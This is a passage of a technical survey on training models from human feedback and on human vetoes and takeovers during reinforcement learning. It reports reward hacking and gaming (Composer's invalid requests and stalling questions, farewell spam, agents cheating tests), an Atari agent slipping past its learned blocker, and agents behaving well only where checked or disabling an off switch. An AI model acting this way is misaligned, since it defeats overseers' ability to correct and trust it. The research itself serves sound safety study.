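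Jung, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Binary Classifier Optimization for Large Language Model Alignment*, offered a simpler explanation for why single verdicts work. Suppose the trainer treats the implied reward as the output of an ordinary classifier that should be positive for good replies and negative for bad ones. They proved that the classifier's loss is always larger than DPO's loss on the same pairs:

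−ln σ(r_good − r_bad) < −ln σ(r_good) − ln σ(−r_bad)

Reducing the right-hand side therefore lowers an upper bound on the left-hand side, though the bound can be loose. With rewards of 2 for the good reply and 1 for the bad one, DPO's loss is 0.31 and the classifier's is 1.44, because any positive reward means the classifier predicts approval. Subtracting the midpoint, 1.5, from both rewards lowers the classifier's loss to 0.95. Jung and colleagues include this shift in their method, using the average rewards of the good and bad examples.

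On one public preference set, Jung and colleagues found that KTO produced only about half of DPO's improvement, while the shifted classifier did roughly as well as DPO. This appears to contradict the earlier results of Ethayarajh and colleagues, who had tried a loss of almost the same form as the classifier's and seen mathematics accuracy fall from 53.5% to 42.5%. The learning rate may explain part of the difference, because Jung and colleagues used the same rate for every method, and KTO usually needs a rate two to ten times as high as DPO's. The ranking of these losses is less certain than either set of results suggests.

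If a chatbot writes well but codes badly, most of its thumbs up will come from writing prompts and most of its thumbs down from coding prompts. A model trained on these ratings can learn that its answers to coding questions are bad in general, without learning which code was wrong. Jung and colleagues trained a small classifier to predict from the prompt alone whether a reply was approved or rejected, and used it to reweight the rejections. If a prompt is four times as likely to appear among rejections as among approvals, its rejection gets a weight of 0.25. They tested this in a simulation where only a quarter of the prompts had both a good and a bad reply. Among the other prompts, one task appeared only in rejections. KTO made the model worse at that task than before training, while the reweighted method improved it.

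A later test applied KTO to coding agents. For *The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, 2026), a report from the developers of the Qwen models, human annotators' labels divided recorded sessions into positive, neutral and negative stretches, each covering the agent's whole response to one user request. The simplest way to use such labels is to imitate the sessions but give the negative stretches less weight. This was fragile. Average scores on three versions of SWE-bench, a test of repairing real software, were:

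| Weight on negative stretches | Average score |
|---|---|
| 1.0 (labels ignored) | 41.8% |
| 0.8 | 44.4% |
| 0.5 | 35.1% |
| 0 | 37.2% |

Discarding every stretch that displeased the user also discards a good deal of competent work. Reweighting can't make the model less likely to repeat a mistake, because even a small positive weight reinforces it, but applying a KTO loss to each stretch can. The KTO loss raised the score on SWE-bench Verified, one of the three SWE-bench versions, from 54.2% to 59.8%, while reweighting raised it by one point. It also raised the score on an internal benchmark from 14.8% to 28.1%. Both methods used the same labels, so the difference comes from the loss.

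### Predicted approval as a reward

Stored verdicts apply to replies that the model or an earlier version has already written. A classifier trained on the same verdicts can score new replies, and it is the natural choice when verdicts are rare. Users of Meta's AI chatbot put a heart on about one in a thousand of its messages. Han and colleagues trained a classifier on a million examples to predict which messages would get a heart.

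They chose hearts over thumbs partly because hearts were most strongly correlated with users coming back. A user whose share of hearts on the first day was ten percentage points higher had 8% higher odds of still being active in the second week, while the same difference in thumbs up went with 5% higher odds. This is a correlation, and people who give hearts may already like the product more. A message without a heart counted as a negative example, although most people who like a message don't mark it.

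To give the classifier enough hearts to learn from, the researchers raised the share of messages with hearts in the training data to 10%. This inflates its predictions. After adjusting the odds for the actual rate of hearts, a message with a predicted chance of 50% should get a heart about 0.9% of the time. The inflation doesn't change how the classifier ranks messages. On later conversations, it ranked a message that got a heart above one that didn't 85% of the time. The researchers also used it to score ten earlier versions of the chatbot on 10,000 fixed prompts. The average predictions had a correlation of 0.95 with the changes in the rate of hearts when those versions went live. None of the ten had been trained to earn hearts, so the correlation is better evidence for using the classifier to check a new model before release than for using it as a reward.

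The researchers then did use it as a reward, alongside reward models for helpfulness and safety. At each step, a 70-billion-parameter model wrote four replies to a prompt, and the trainer updated it towards the one with the highest reward. Helpfulness and safety had weights of 0.7 and 0.3 throughout, and three versions of the model differed only in the weight on hearts. Live tests exposed each version to at least a million prompts:

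| Weight on hearts | Change in average prediction | Change in live hearts | Helpfulness score | Messages containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 1.53 | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +18% | +9.7% | 1.46 | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +33% | +28% | 1.28 | 2.8% |

The live gains were smaller than the classifier's predictions suggested, but hearts are so rare that the margins of error are wide even with a million prompts. The 95% intervals are 0.7% to 18.7% for the middle version and 18.7% to 37.4% for the last, so the predictions may have been right.

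Han and colleagues report the loss of helpfulness as 4% and 16%. These percentages are hard to interpret because a reward model's score has an arbitrary zero point. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a drop of 0.07 in the score means that annotators would prefer the original model's reply about 52% of the time, and a drop of 0.25 about 56%. The last version was therefore noticeably but not drastically less helpful.

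The farewells were reward hacking, since people often give a heart as they leave. In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one. The version that gave hearts the most weight sometimes said goodbye turn after turn to a user who was still typing. But farewells can't explain most of the extra hearts. If they were still twice as likely as average to earn one, raising their share of messages from 0.72% to 2.8% would add only about 2% to the total. The more visible change was a warmer, bubblier tone, and the largest gains came in role-play, relationship support and casual chat. Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions. The researchers suggest rewarding hearts only when the helpfulness score is high, instead of adding the two scores.

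*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026), by another, more sceptical team at Meta, describes 15 versions of a model behind the AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The team trained classifiers to predict thumbs up and whether the user would carry on chatting. After one version failed, they concluded that reinforcement learning should not directly optimise these predictions. Like the heart classifier, the thumbs-up classifier favoured closing pleasantries. It also undervalued clarifying questions, because users give the thumbs up to the answer that follows instead of the question. Some kinds of conversation attract more praise than others, so a classifier can predict well by recognising the topic. It can also mistake a user's good mood in an earlier turn for satisfaction with the latest reply.

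Nie and colleagues kept the predictions of approval only as extra scores for ranking candidate replies. Their main signal was a reward model trained on annotators' paired preferences. Han and colleagues similarly picked the best of several candidates and gave hearts less than half the weight. Together, the two reports support using predicted approval as a supplement, with someone tuning its weight while checking what else changes.

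### The payoff threshold

When verdicts are plentiful, a developer can skip the classifier and use each one as a reward. This requires choosing numbers for yes, no and silence, and the choice determines what the model learns from them. Suppose an accepted suggestion earns a, a rejected one earns −b and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, a suggestion has an expected reward of ap − b(1 − p), which is positive only if

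p > b/(a + b)

The best policy makes a suggestion above this threshold and stays silent below it. Multiplying both payoffs by the same number doesn't change the threshold, which depends only on their ratio. If the payoff for silence is c instead of 0, the threshold becomes (b + c)/(a + b).

| Accepted | Rejected | Silence | Suggests when the chance of acceptance is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
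| 0.75 | −0.25 | 0 | 25% |
| 0.75 | −0.25 | 0.1 | 35% |
| 1 | −1 | 0 | 50% |
| 1 | −9 | 0 | 90% |

The same user responses could therefore train a model that makes suggestions constantly or one that hardly ever makes them. Cursor's simplified payoffs for Tab, 0.75 for an accepted suggestion and −0.25 for a rejected one, reflect a judgment that an unwanted suggestion does a third as much harm as a wanted one does good. The reward that Jackson and colleagues use in practice also depends on the length of the suggestion and on further suggestions elsewhere in the code.

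A simpler design leaves the model unchanged and hides its weaker suggestions. In 2022, the programmer Parth Thakkar found that GitHub Copilot, a rival coding assistant, scored each suggestion from 11 features, such as the programming language and whether the user had accepted the last suggestion, and hid those that scored below 15%. Cursor instead trained its Tab model with policy-gradient updates. Repeated updates make the model less likely to show a suggestion with a 10% chance of acceptance, because its expected reward is −0.15, and more likely to show one with a 60% chance, because its expected reward is +0.35.

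The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and its acceptance rate was 28% higher. Multiplying 0.79 by 1.28 gives 1.01, so the number of accepted suggestions stayed about the same, and nearly all of the reduction was in rejected ones. Cursor's post gives no absolute rates, but *Predicting Developer Acceptance of AI-Generated Code Suggestions* (2026) cites a study in which developers rejected about 70% of Copilot's suggestions. If the old Tab model had the same rejection rate, then for every 100 suggestions it made, accepted ones would have gone from 30 to 30.3 and rejected ones from 70 to 48.7. Hiding suggestions can't increase the number that people accept, so the new model probably also made some better suggestions. Accepted suggestions may still contain bugs, which this reward doesn't measure.

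The policy-gradient formula is valid only for outputs from the current policy, so after each update Cursor has to release the new model and wait for users to react to it. Each step takes one and a half to two hours, and few companies have enough traffic to do this. Learning from live users also rules out GRPO, which compares several attempts at the same prompt, because a user sees only one suggestion. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* (2025) describes an effort to reproduce Cursor's method with an algorithm that needs only one attempt per prompt. RLinf modified an open-source code editor to record a rejection if the user typed something else or let ten seconds pass without accepting. For lack of users, the experiment instead used a language model to score each suggestion from 0 to 10. The score of a model with 1.5 billion parameters rose from 4.5 to 6.9, above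 the 6.5 of a model 20 times its size. The same language model provided both the training signal and the final scores, so the experiment shows that the update works, but not that programmers would like the results.

### Composer and the value of doing nothing

Cursor later applied live training to Composer, its coding agent. An agent's work doesn't end in a single accept or ignore, so Jackson and colleagues combined several user reactions into a reward. In each cycle, Cursor collects billions of tokens from users' sessions, converts the reactions into rewards, and updates the weights. It then tests the new version to catch anything that has become worse, and releases it if it passes. The cycle takes about five hours, so several versions can go out in a day, and nearly all the data comes from the version in training.

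In a live comparison for Composer 1.5, the agent's edits stayed in the codebase 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages, and response times fell by 10.3%. These gains are modest, and the first two measure the kind of reaction that the reward was built from, so they are better evidence that the training worked as intended than that the code improved.

Composer learned two ways to exploit the reward, and the payoff threshold helps to explain both. An agent has to write its requests to read a file or run a command in a fixed format. Cursor at first discarded any example with an invalid request. Composer learned to send an invalid request when it was likely to fail the task, which avoided a negative reward. A discarded example causes no update, so training never rewarded invalid requests directly. But genuine attempts at hard tasks often failed and became less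 likely, which shifted probability to other actions, including invalid requests, which training never penalized. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid requests as negative examples.

In the other exploit, Composer asked clarifying questions to put off risky edits. A question had the same role in Composer's reward as silence had in Tab's. Tab's designers wanted it to stay silent when its chance of success was low, but Composer's questions left hard work undone. Because the reward never made asking worse than editing badly, the rate of editing would have kept falling if Cursor hadn't changed the formula. Meta's thumbs-up classifier had the opposite bias and undervalued questions. In both cases, the reward hardly reflected what users thought of the question itself.

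Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is easier to catch in live training than in simulated training, because real users complain when the agent fails them. That holds for faults that users notice, but Cursor caught its agent's excessive questions by monitoring how often the agent edited code.

### Scores, edits and comments

All of these methods can use graded scores. A policy-gradient update can use any number as a reward. For KTO, Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest treating scores above some threshold as good and the rest as bad, and giving extreme scores more weight. Without the weights, much of the detail is lost. Jung and colleagues, for example, counted a helpfulness score of 5 as a thumbs up and anything lower as a thumbs down, so a 4 and a 1 were treated the same. Conversely, a classifier turns many people's verdicts into a graded probability. Nie and colleagues trained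 two models that differed only in how they used feedback on candidate replies. The one that used the reward model's scores for all its candidates had a 1.52% advantage in a measure of user engagement over the one trained on a preference between candidates.

Even a finer score leaves out the reasons for it. Luo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback without Scalar Rewards*, point out that "redundant but correct" and "compact but full of typos" might both become 0.8. They trained a model to produce a reply given the prompt and the comment that reply had received. After training, the user puts the desired comment before the prompt, for instance that the code is correct and efficient, and the model writes a reply to match. In their first experiments, this did at least as well as GRPO. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *RLBFF*, kept the yes-or-no format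 but extracted several answers from each written comment, one for each principle it addressed, such as accuracy or readability. In the failing-test example, the reviewer's rejection of the rewrite would become a yes for "does it work?" and a no for "is it easy to review?"

Programmers also provide a demonstration whenever they fix a model's mistake. This takes them no extra effort and supplies the right answer, which a rejection doesn't. *Echo* (Dong, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that collects these corrections at the technology company Tencent. When the model makes a suggestion, the system records the text before and after the cursor. Once the programmer moves on, it takes whatever code is now between those two pieces of text as the right answer, and another language model trims it to the length of a suggestion. Training on these answers raised the acceptance rate to 35.7%,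 from 25.7% for a model trained on fixed data. That comparison doesn't show whether edits are a better training signal than accept and reject decisions.

### Labels on steps and labels on answers

As agents take on longer tasks, Jackson and colleagues expect feedback to become rarer but clearer, because the user will judge a finished result. Researchers had already compared judging results with judging steps in mathematics. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022), Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind compared labels on each step of a solution with labels on the final answer. For school-level problems, both led to about the same share of correct answers, but models trained only on final answers more often reached them through faulty reasoning. A year later, in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI had people mark each step of solutions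 to harder problems as correct, incorrect or neutral. A reward model trained on these marks was better at picking out a correct solution from many candidates than one trained on final answers.

Having people label each step did not become the standard method. It requires a reader who can follow every line, whereas a computer can check the final answer to a mathematics problem or run a program's tests at almost no expense. Wang and colleagues name human feedback and such automatic checks as the two main ways to apply reinforcement learning to language models.

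Step-level feedback has since returned, mostly from software. *Step-KTO* (2025) adds together two KTO losses, one for whether the final answer is right and one for yes-or-no verdicts on the steps, each with its own reference point. *Reinforcement Learning from Compiler and Language Server Feedback* (Zhang, 2025) rewards each step a coding agent takes, using programs that developers already use to find errors. Part of the reward is the change in reported errors, so an agent that repeatedly breaks and repairs the same line gains nothing overall from that part.

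*The Verification Horizon* returns to judging the process because tests check only the final state of the code and don't show whether an agent worked out a repair or found the published solution online. The Qwen Team added an automatic monitor that reviews the agent's commands and edits, and a filter that removes tasks whose tests don't match their instructions. Across three versions of SWE-bench, the share of tasks the agent passed by cheating fell from 28.57% to 0.56%, and the share it solved legitimately rose from 40.22% to 60.53%.

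## Blocking actions while the agent learns

Cursor can let its Tab model learn from rejected code suggestions because a user loses only a second or two rejecting one. Some mistakes are unacceptable even once, such as driving into a pedestrian or deleting the only copy of a database. An agent that learns purely by trial and error has no reason to avoid an action until it has been penalized for that action or a similar one. A penalty of any size comes after the damage, but a veto can stop even the first attempt.

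### From reviewer to blocker

In *Trial without Error* (2017), Saunders, Sastry and colleagues tried to train agents without a single disaster. They considered two alternatives to a human veto and found both insufficient. Training in a simulation is harmless, but no simulation models people accurately, and safety matters most in tasks that involve people. An agent can also start by imitating a careful person, but it will sometimes depart from that person's example, and later reinforcement learning can bring dangerous actions back.

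Their scheme leaves the definition of a disaster to the reviewer. It covers any action that the reviewer finds unacceptable under all circumstances, even at the start of training. A learning car may drive too slowly, but it may not hit anyone. The scheme has five steps:

1. The agent proposes an action, and the reviewer sees the proposal and the current state before anything happens.
2. If the action would be a disaster, the reviewer sends a safe action to the environment instead. The agent receives a penalty in place of the reward that the safe action earned. Any other action goes ahead as usual.
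3. The software stores every state and proposed action, labelled "blocked" or "allowed".
4. The developers train a classifier, the blocker, to predict these labels, and test it on examples that they kept out of its training.
5. When the blocker does well enough on the test, it replaces the reviewer and screens every action from then on.

The blocker gives each proposed action a score between 0 and 1 and blocks those above a threshold. The threshold can start very low, because missing a disaster defeats the purpose of the scheme, while blocking a harmless action only slows learning a little. A low threshold blocks many harmless actions, so it can be raised, but only until the agent can learn the task. Suppose every disaster in the test scores at least 0.2 and 95% of harmless actions score below 0.1. A threshold of 0.15 then catches every disaster and blocks at most 5% of harmless actions,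 whereas the usual threshold of 0.5 might miss some disasters.

A blocker that misses nothing in testing may still miss disasters later. If it catches all 120 disasters in a test, its true miss rate could be as high as 2.5% (the upper end of a 95% confidence interval). At that rate, an agent that attempted 1,000 disasters would cause about 25.

### Results in three Atari games

An agent's deaths in an Atari game do no real harm, so the researchers chose certain events to count as disasters. The reviewer could prevent each one at the last moment without any skill at the game. Two of the researchers acted as reviewers for about four and a half hours, with the game slowed down. The blocker then took over for 12 to 24 hours at full speed.

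For comparison, one agent had no oversight. Another had a reviewer who blocked its disasters at first, but afterwards it received only penalties.

| Game | Disaster | No oversight | Penalties only | Blocker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | Moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen | over 10,000 | never stopped | 0 |
| Space Invaders | Shooting one's own barriers | over 10,000 | never stopped | 0 |
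| Road Runner | Dying on Level 1 | over 10,000 (0.005 per frame) | never stopped | 0.0001 per frame |

With blocking, the agents still learned to play, and they improved faster and reached higher scores than the penalised agents. The Road Runner blocker cut deaths by a factor of 50, to 0.0001 per frame, which is still 100 deaths in a million frames.

In Pong and Road Runner, the penalty for a disaster was larger than any reward the agent could get in an episode, so no gain from a disaster could outweigh it. Space Invaders was a less fair test of penalties because the learning algorithm used in that game reduced every reward to +1 or −1.

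The penalised Pong agent kept relapsing because of catastrophic forgetting, in which a neural network loses old lessons as it learns new ones. Once the agent avoids the bottom of the screen, it gets no further experience there, and later updates can erase what it knew. Saunders and colleagues checked this by counting how often a trained agent attempted a disaster while the blocker was still in place. They switched off two possible causes, further learning and randomness in the choice of actions:

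| Choice of actions | Attempts per episode, still learning | Attempts per episode, learning off |
|---|---|---|
| Random, by the policy's probabilities | 0.012 | 0.003 |
| Always the most probable action | 0.079 | 0 |

Removing the randomness did not help while the agent was learning. Even after it had mastered the game, the probability it assigned to a disastrous action varied between one in a billion and three in ten. A blocker for such an agent therefore has to stay in place as long as the agent is learning.

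### How an agent got past the blocker

Because of a flaw in Road Runner's scoring, an agent that dies at the right moment repeats part of Level 1, where it can earn more points than on Level 2. The agent therefore gains from any way of dying that the blocker fails to recognise, and exploiting these failures is an example of gaming a learned judge.

An early blocker kept deaths low for 16 million frames. Then the agent learned to run along the top of the screen to the right-hand corner and wait there for the Coyote, its pursuer, to kill it. The scene looked different from the rest of the game, which is presumably why the blocker failed to stop it. The death rate rose almost to the level of an agent without oversight.

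The researchers searched the blocker's 20,000 training frames for wrong labels. Twenty minutes of corrections, followed by retraining, reduced the average death rate from 0.002 to 0.0001 per frame.

A larger penalty for blocked attempts would not have solved the problem. Suppose the blocker misses an attempt with probability m, a missed attempt earns the agent G, and a blocked one costs it P. Attempts pay off on average if

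mG > (1 − m)P

With G = 100 and m = 1%, any penalty above about 1 deters the agent. But in a place where the blocker misses almost every attempt, m is close to 1, and even a very large penalty has little effect because the agent rarely receives it.

The Pong blocker was more robust. It stopped every disaster by agents with other designs, including one that the researchers had previously rewarded for entering the forbidden zone. The Pong disaster depends only on where the paddle is, so there are fewer unfamiliar ways to cause it.

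### The cost in human time

The reviewer has to watch until the blocker has seen enough disasters to learn from. Saunders and colleagues estimate the time as

time = time per label × observations per disaster × disasters needed

In Pong, the reviewer took 0.8 seconds per observation, the agent attempted a disaster once in 166 observations, and the blocker needed 120 examples of these attempts. The total review time was therefore 0.8 × 166 × 120 = 15,936 seconds, or about 4.4 hours.

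Disasters were frequent only because the agent had just begun learning. After 200,000 frames it attempted one about once in 100,000 observations. If the reviewer had started with the agent at that stage, collecting the same 120 examples would have taken 9.6 million seconds, or about 110 days without a break. Review also takes longer if disasters happen only late in a game. In Montezuma's Revenge, an agent might need 100 million frames to reach every room with a ledge to fall from. Watching them at 0.8 seconds each would take two and a half years.

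Penalties for blocked attempts can further increase the human time needed by making the agent too cautious to produce examples. In Space Invaders, the agent starts on the left. After the reviewer had blocked it from shooting the left-hand barrier, it stayed to the left of that barrier and never reached the other two. The researchers estimated that collecting examples for all three barriers would take 70 hours. They solved this by starting some episodes with the agent in the centre or on the right.

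A developer can save time by making the agent seek out disasters while the reviewer is watching. If the agent had attempted one in every 10 observations, the Pong session would have been cut to 16 minutes. The developer can also call the reviewer only when the agent is close to danger or in an unfamiliar state. But the rule for calling the reviewer must then never miss a new kind of disaster, and building such a rule is nearly as hard as building a perfect blocker.

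Prakash, Khatwani and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Safety in Reinforcement Learning Using Model-Based Architectures and Human Intervention*, tried to train a blocker with fewer labels. Their agent first learned to predict the results of its actions and plan with those predictions, then switched to ordinary trial and error. They tested it on a small island where entering the water counted as a disaster. A blocker trained on 1,000 labelled steps from the planning agent caught all the disasters in a test, while one trained on an ordinary agent's steps caught 96%.

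During training, however, the ordinary agent had 157 disasters with its blocker, compared with 188 without one. The planning agent had 22 with its blocker and 100 without. The researchers had deliberately stopped at 1,000 labels to compare imperfect blockers, and more labels might have prevented more disasters. Even so, the 22 disasters show that a blocker with a perfect test result can still fail during training.

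### A veto that works with any agent

The Atari scheme built on an earlier proposal by some of the same researchers. *Agent-Agnostic Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) places a program between the agent and its environment. The program can change the actions the agent sends and the states and rewards it receives. Because it needs no access to the agent's internal workings, it can supervise any learning algorithm.

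In one example, an agent crosses a grid with pits of lava. If it tries to step into one, the program withholds the action from the environment and returns the agent's current square with a reward of −200 or lower. The agent can't distinguish this veto from hitting a wall that carries a large penalty. On a small grid, the program can store each veto in a table, and the reviewer can leave once the agent has tried every disastrous move. In larger environments, the same situation rarely occurs twice, so a classifier has to replace the table.

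Abel and colleagues also showed how a reviewer with rough knowledge can avoid blocking the best action. If the reviewer's estimate of each action's value is wrong by at most β, the program allows only actions whose estimates are within 2β of the highest estimate.

- The best action always passes. Its estimate is at most β too low, and the highest estimate is at most β above the true best value, so the two differ by no more than 2β.
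- No allowed action is more than 4β worse than the best. The allowed action's estimate may be β too high, the best action's estimate may be β too low, and the rule permits a gap of 2β.

If the scores in the failing-test example are true values, editing the function is worth 9, asking the user 6, rewriting the module 4 and deleting the test 0. With β = 2, the rule never blocks editing and always blocks deleting, which is 9 points worse. Whether it blocks the other two depends on the errors. The proof limits the loss from a single action, assuming that the agent acts perfectly afterwards. An agent that makes an allowed mistake at every step can lose more than 4β in total.

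One experiment tested vetoes in Catcher, a simplified version of Pong, with a program in place of a human reviewer. Moving the paddle too fast counted as a disaster. After 400,000 actions, an agent that received only penalties performed almost as well as one whose disastrous actions were blocked, though its total return over the whole period was about five times worse. Penalties can therefore work eventually in a simple game, but the agent causes many disasters early on.

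Vetoes can also speed up learning where no disaster is possible. In a simulated taxi task, the program stopped the agent from dropping its passenger anywhere except the destination. This ruled out many useless situations, and both learning algorithms tested earned more reward.

### What goes into the record

When a reviewer replaces an action, the developer must decide which action to record and what reward to attach to it. Suppose the coding agent proposes deleting the test, the reviewer substitutes an edit to the faulty function, and all the tests pass, which gives a reward of 1.

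| Record | What the agent can learn |
|---|---|
| Delete the test, reward 1 | Proposing to delete the test works well |
| Edit the function, reward 1 | Editing works well; nothing about deleting |
| Delete the test, penalty | Deleting is bad; nothing about editing |
| Both actions, the edit with its reward and the deletion with a penalty | Editing works well and deleting is bad |

The first record is dangerous if the reviewer ever leaves, because it credits the agent's proposed action with the result of the reviewer's correction. The second leaves the agent free to keep proposing the deletion, so the veto has to remain in place. The third, which is the Atari scheme, discourages further attempts. This matters if each attempt takes up a reviewer's time or if the blocker may fail.

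If the program returns the agent to the same state, a blocked attempt slightly reduces the agent's return even without a penalty. With a discount factor of 0.99, the one-step delay reduces the return by 1%. That may be enough to teach the agent not to repeat the attempt, without making it avoid the whole area as the Space Invaders agent did.

### How learning algorithms respond to overrides

The effect of an override also depends on the learning algorithm. Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, studied environments in which the executed action can differ from the one the policy chose. They compared four algorithms:

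- Q-learning values the next state by the best action available there, even if a supervisor would never allow that action. It therefore learns as if overrides did not exist.
- Virtual Sarsa values the next state by an action drawn from the agent's own policy. It too ends up ignoring overrides.
- Empirical Sarsa uses the next action that was really executed. It takes future overrides into account, and can learn to avoid states where a supervisor will intervene, but it ignores an override of the present action.
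- Evolution strategies try many slightly different policies and keep those with the highest total reward. Any behaviour that gets around the supervisor and earns more reward will survive.

In the main experiment, the agent chooses between doing a task in a simulation and doing it in reality. Honest work earns 0 points in the simulation and 2 in reality, and exploiting a flaw in the reward earns one more point in either place. If the agent chooses reality, a supervisor first checks what the agent's policy would do in the simulation. If the policy would exploit the flaw there, the supervisor aborts the real task and the agent loses 3 points. One time in ten, the agent ends up in the place it did not choose.

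| Algorithm | Choice | In the simulation | In reality | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning, virtual Sarsa | reality | exploits | tries to exploit; supervisor aborts | −2.6 |
| Empirical Sarsa | simulation | exploits | tries to exploit; supervisor aborts | 0.6 |
| Evolution strategies | reality | works honestly | exploits | 2.7 |

An agent that was honest everywhere and chose reality would average 1.8. The evolution strategies did better by behaving well only where the supervisor was checking. All 100 training runs of each algorithm gave the same result. Langlois and Everitt consider Q-learning and virtual Sarsa arguably preferable despite their low reward, because their open attempts show the designer that the reward has a flaw.

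The algorithms split the same way in a game where a supervisor could stop the agent unless it first disabled an off switch. Q-learning and virtual Sarsa left the switch alone, and the other two disabled it. But ignoring interference is a disadvantage when the agent itself causes it. In another game, a bottle of whisky gave a small reward but made the agent's later moves partly random. Q-learning and virtual Sarsa drank it, and the other two avoided it.

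A designer can get the right behaviour in both games by choosing which actions to record. If the record contains the executed actions, Q-learning does not account for the overrides, which is what a supervisor with an off switch wants. If it contains the intended actions, Q-learning treats the drunken stumbling as part of the environment and learns to avoid the whisky.

The proof that overrides don't affect what Q-learning learns assumes that the agent keeps carrying out every action in every state. A perfect veto prevents this, so the agent never tests its estimate of a blocked action's value.

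### Taking over as a rejection

A person who supervises a learning robot usually takes the controls and moves the robot themselves before handing it back, rather than just blocking its action. By taking over, the person rejects what the robot was doing, substitutes a safe action and gives a short demonstration. Recent methods differ mainly in which of these they use for training.

*RLIF* (Luo, Dong and colleagues, 2023) uses only the rejection as a reward. The step just before a takeover gets −1, every other step gets 0, and an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm trains the agent on these rewards. The method relies on the rejection alone because people can often recognise a mistake without being able to correct it well. For example, a safety driver who brakes hard just before a collision has intervened at the right time, but the car should learn to avoid such situations rather than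 to brake at the last moment.

They tested this in simulations with experts of varying skill. In one condition, the experts usually intervened when their own action was clearly better than the robot's, according to a separate estimate of action values. In another, they intervened at random. The comparison method, HG-DAgger, trains the robot to imitate the expert's corrections. A score of 100 is roughly what a good expert achieves.

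| Task | Expert's score | RLIF, informed timing | RLIF, random timing | HG-DAgger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turning a pen in a robot hand | about 10 | 64 | 28 | 29 |
| Two-legged walking | about 20 | 103 | 19 | 12 |
| One-legged hopping | about 15 | 108 | 75 | 25 |

If a poor expert intervened at the right times, the robot could far surpass the expert. It is unusual, though, for experts to perform a task badly but judge it well, and results worsened when their judgment did. A real operator trained a robot arm to fit a peg into a tight hole with a 100% success rate within 20 minutes. The success rate for unfolding a cloth reached 95%. The operator also has to intervene when the robot does nothing, because if people took over only to prevent damage, a robot that stood still would earn the maximum reward of 0.

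Rewarding the human's actions can encourage the agent to misbehave. In *Learning from Active Human Involvement through Proxy Value Propagation*, Peng, Mo and colleagues (2025) first gave +1 to each action a person took during a takeover. The agent learned to misbehave so that the person would take control and the agent would get the reward. The researchers could not offset this by giving −1 to the rejected actions, because the agent never carried them out and nobody knew which state would have followed. RLIF avoids this problem by penalising the last action the agent carried out before the takeover.

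One solution sets action values directly, without any reward. The human's action gets a value of +1 and the rejected action gets −1. The usual update then spreads these values to earlier states. In a driving simulator, the agent trained for 40,000 steps, with a person in control for 37% of them, and then completed 86% of its test drives. TD3, a standard algorithm that learned from a numeric reward, trained for a million steps and completed 70%.

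The human-supervised agent crashed about 77 times in training, and TD3 crashed about 1,740 times. Both had just under two crashes per thousand steps, so most of the safety gain came from learning in far fewer steps. TD3's rate, however, includes a long period after it had learned to drive reasonably well.

The reviewer's comfort also affected the results. People found it exhausting to supervise an agent whose actions were partly random, because it jittered and swerved without warning. In a second simulator, such an agent required almost twice as much human control as one that always took its preferred action, and it completed 20% of its drives, compared with 73%.

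*Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes HIL-SERL, a system that stores the person's actions during a takeover as extra examples and does not penalise the robot for the takeover. The reward comes from a classifier that uses camera images to decide whether the task is complete. Robots learned tasks such as inserting a memory card and assembling a shelf, mostly in 1 to 2.5 hours. They succeeded in every test, while robots trained by imitation had an average success rate of 49.7%.

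Takeovers were essential for the harder tasks. Without them, even with 200 demonstrations, the success rate was 48% on the memory card task and 0% on the car dashboard task, though it stayed at 100% for flipping an object in a pan. As the robots improved, the share of steps under human control fell to zero. The researchers warn against long takeovers that finish the task, because the robot's earlier mistakes then seem to lead to success. The same error occurs when the coding agent's proposal gets credit for the reviewer's repair.

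### Recent work on takeovers

Two systems from 2026 add the rejection back into this approach as a training signal. *Res-HIL* (Iavorskaia, Dietz and colleagues, 2026) subtracts a penalty from the reward for each of the last few steps before a takeover, since the mistake may have begun earlier. The step i places before the last one loses λρⁱ, where λ is the largest penalty and ρ sets how quickly the penalty shrinks for earlier steps. With λ = 0.1, ρ = 0.5 and three steps, a takeover subtracts 0.1 + 0.05 + 0.025 = 0.175. Ten takeovers in an episode would subtract 1.75 and could outweigh a reward of 1 for success, so the system penalises only the first few. In the paper's tests, the penalty made training substantially more efficient, but learning directly from the person's actions mattered more.

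*ReF-HIL* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) instead ranks up to ten of the robot's actions before each human takeover below what a policy trained on successful human examples would have done. On five tasks, such as routing a cable, the robot first reached 90% success after 18 to 63 minutes, and its final success rates were between 91.7% and 100%. HIL-SERL reached 0% to 16.7% on the same tasks. That gap probably exaggerates the value of the rejection, because HIL-SERL had succeeded on its developers' own tasks with more training time, and ReF-HIL added several other features, including a limit on how much the robot's actions could differ from human-like ones. Removing that limit raised the success rate on one task from 95% to 100%.

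These methods assume that the human's action is usually better than the one it replaces. *Q-OIL* (2026) tested this with eight people who supervised simulated robots. They tended to step in when progress stalled, as RLIF requires, but their action was better than the robot's in only 51.8% to 69.9% of corrections. If each action was equally likely to be better beforehand, a correction provides only 0.001 to 0.12 bits of information about which one was better. The timing of a correction may therefore be a better signal than the human's action.

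Several systems learn from takeovers without relying on them completely. For each state, *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions* (2025) adjusts the balance between copying the person and pursuing the reward. *GAINS* (2026) estimates a range of possible returns for each action and chooses by the low end of the range. This reduced unsafe exploration, and on two real tasks the robot finished faster than the people who had demonstrated the tasks.

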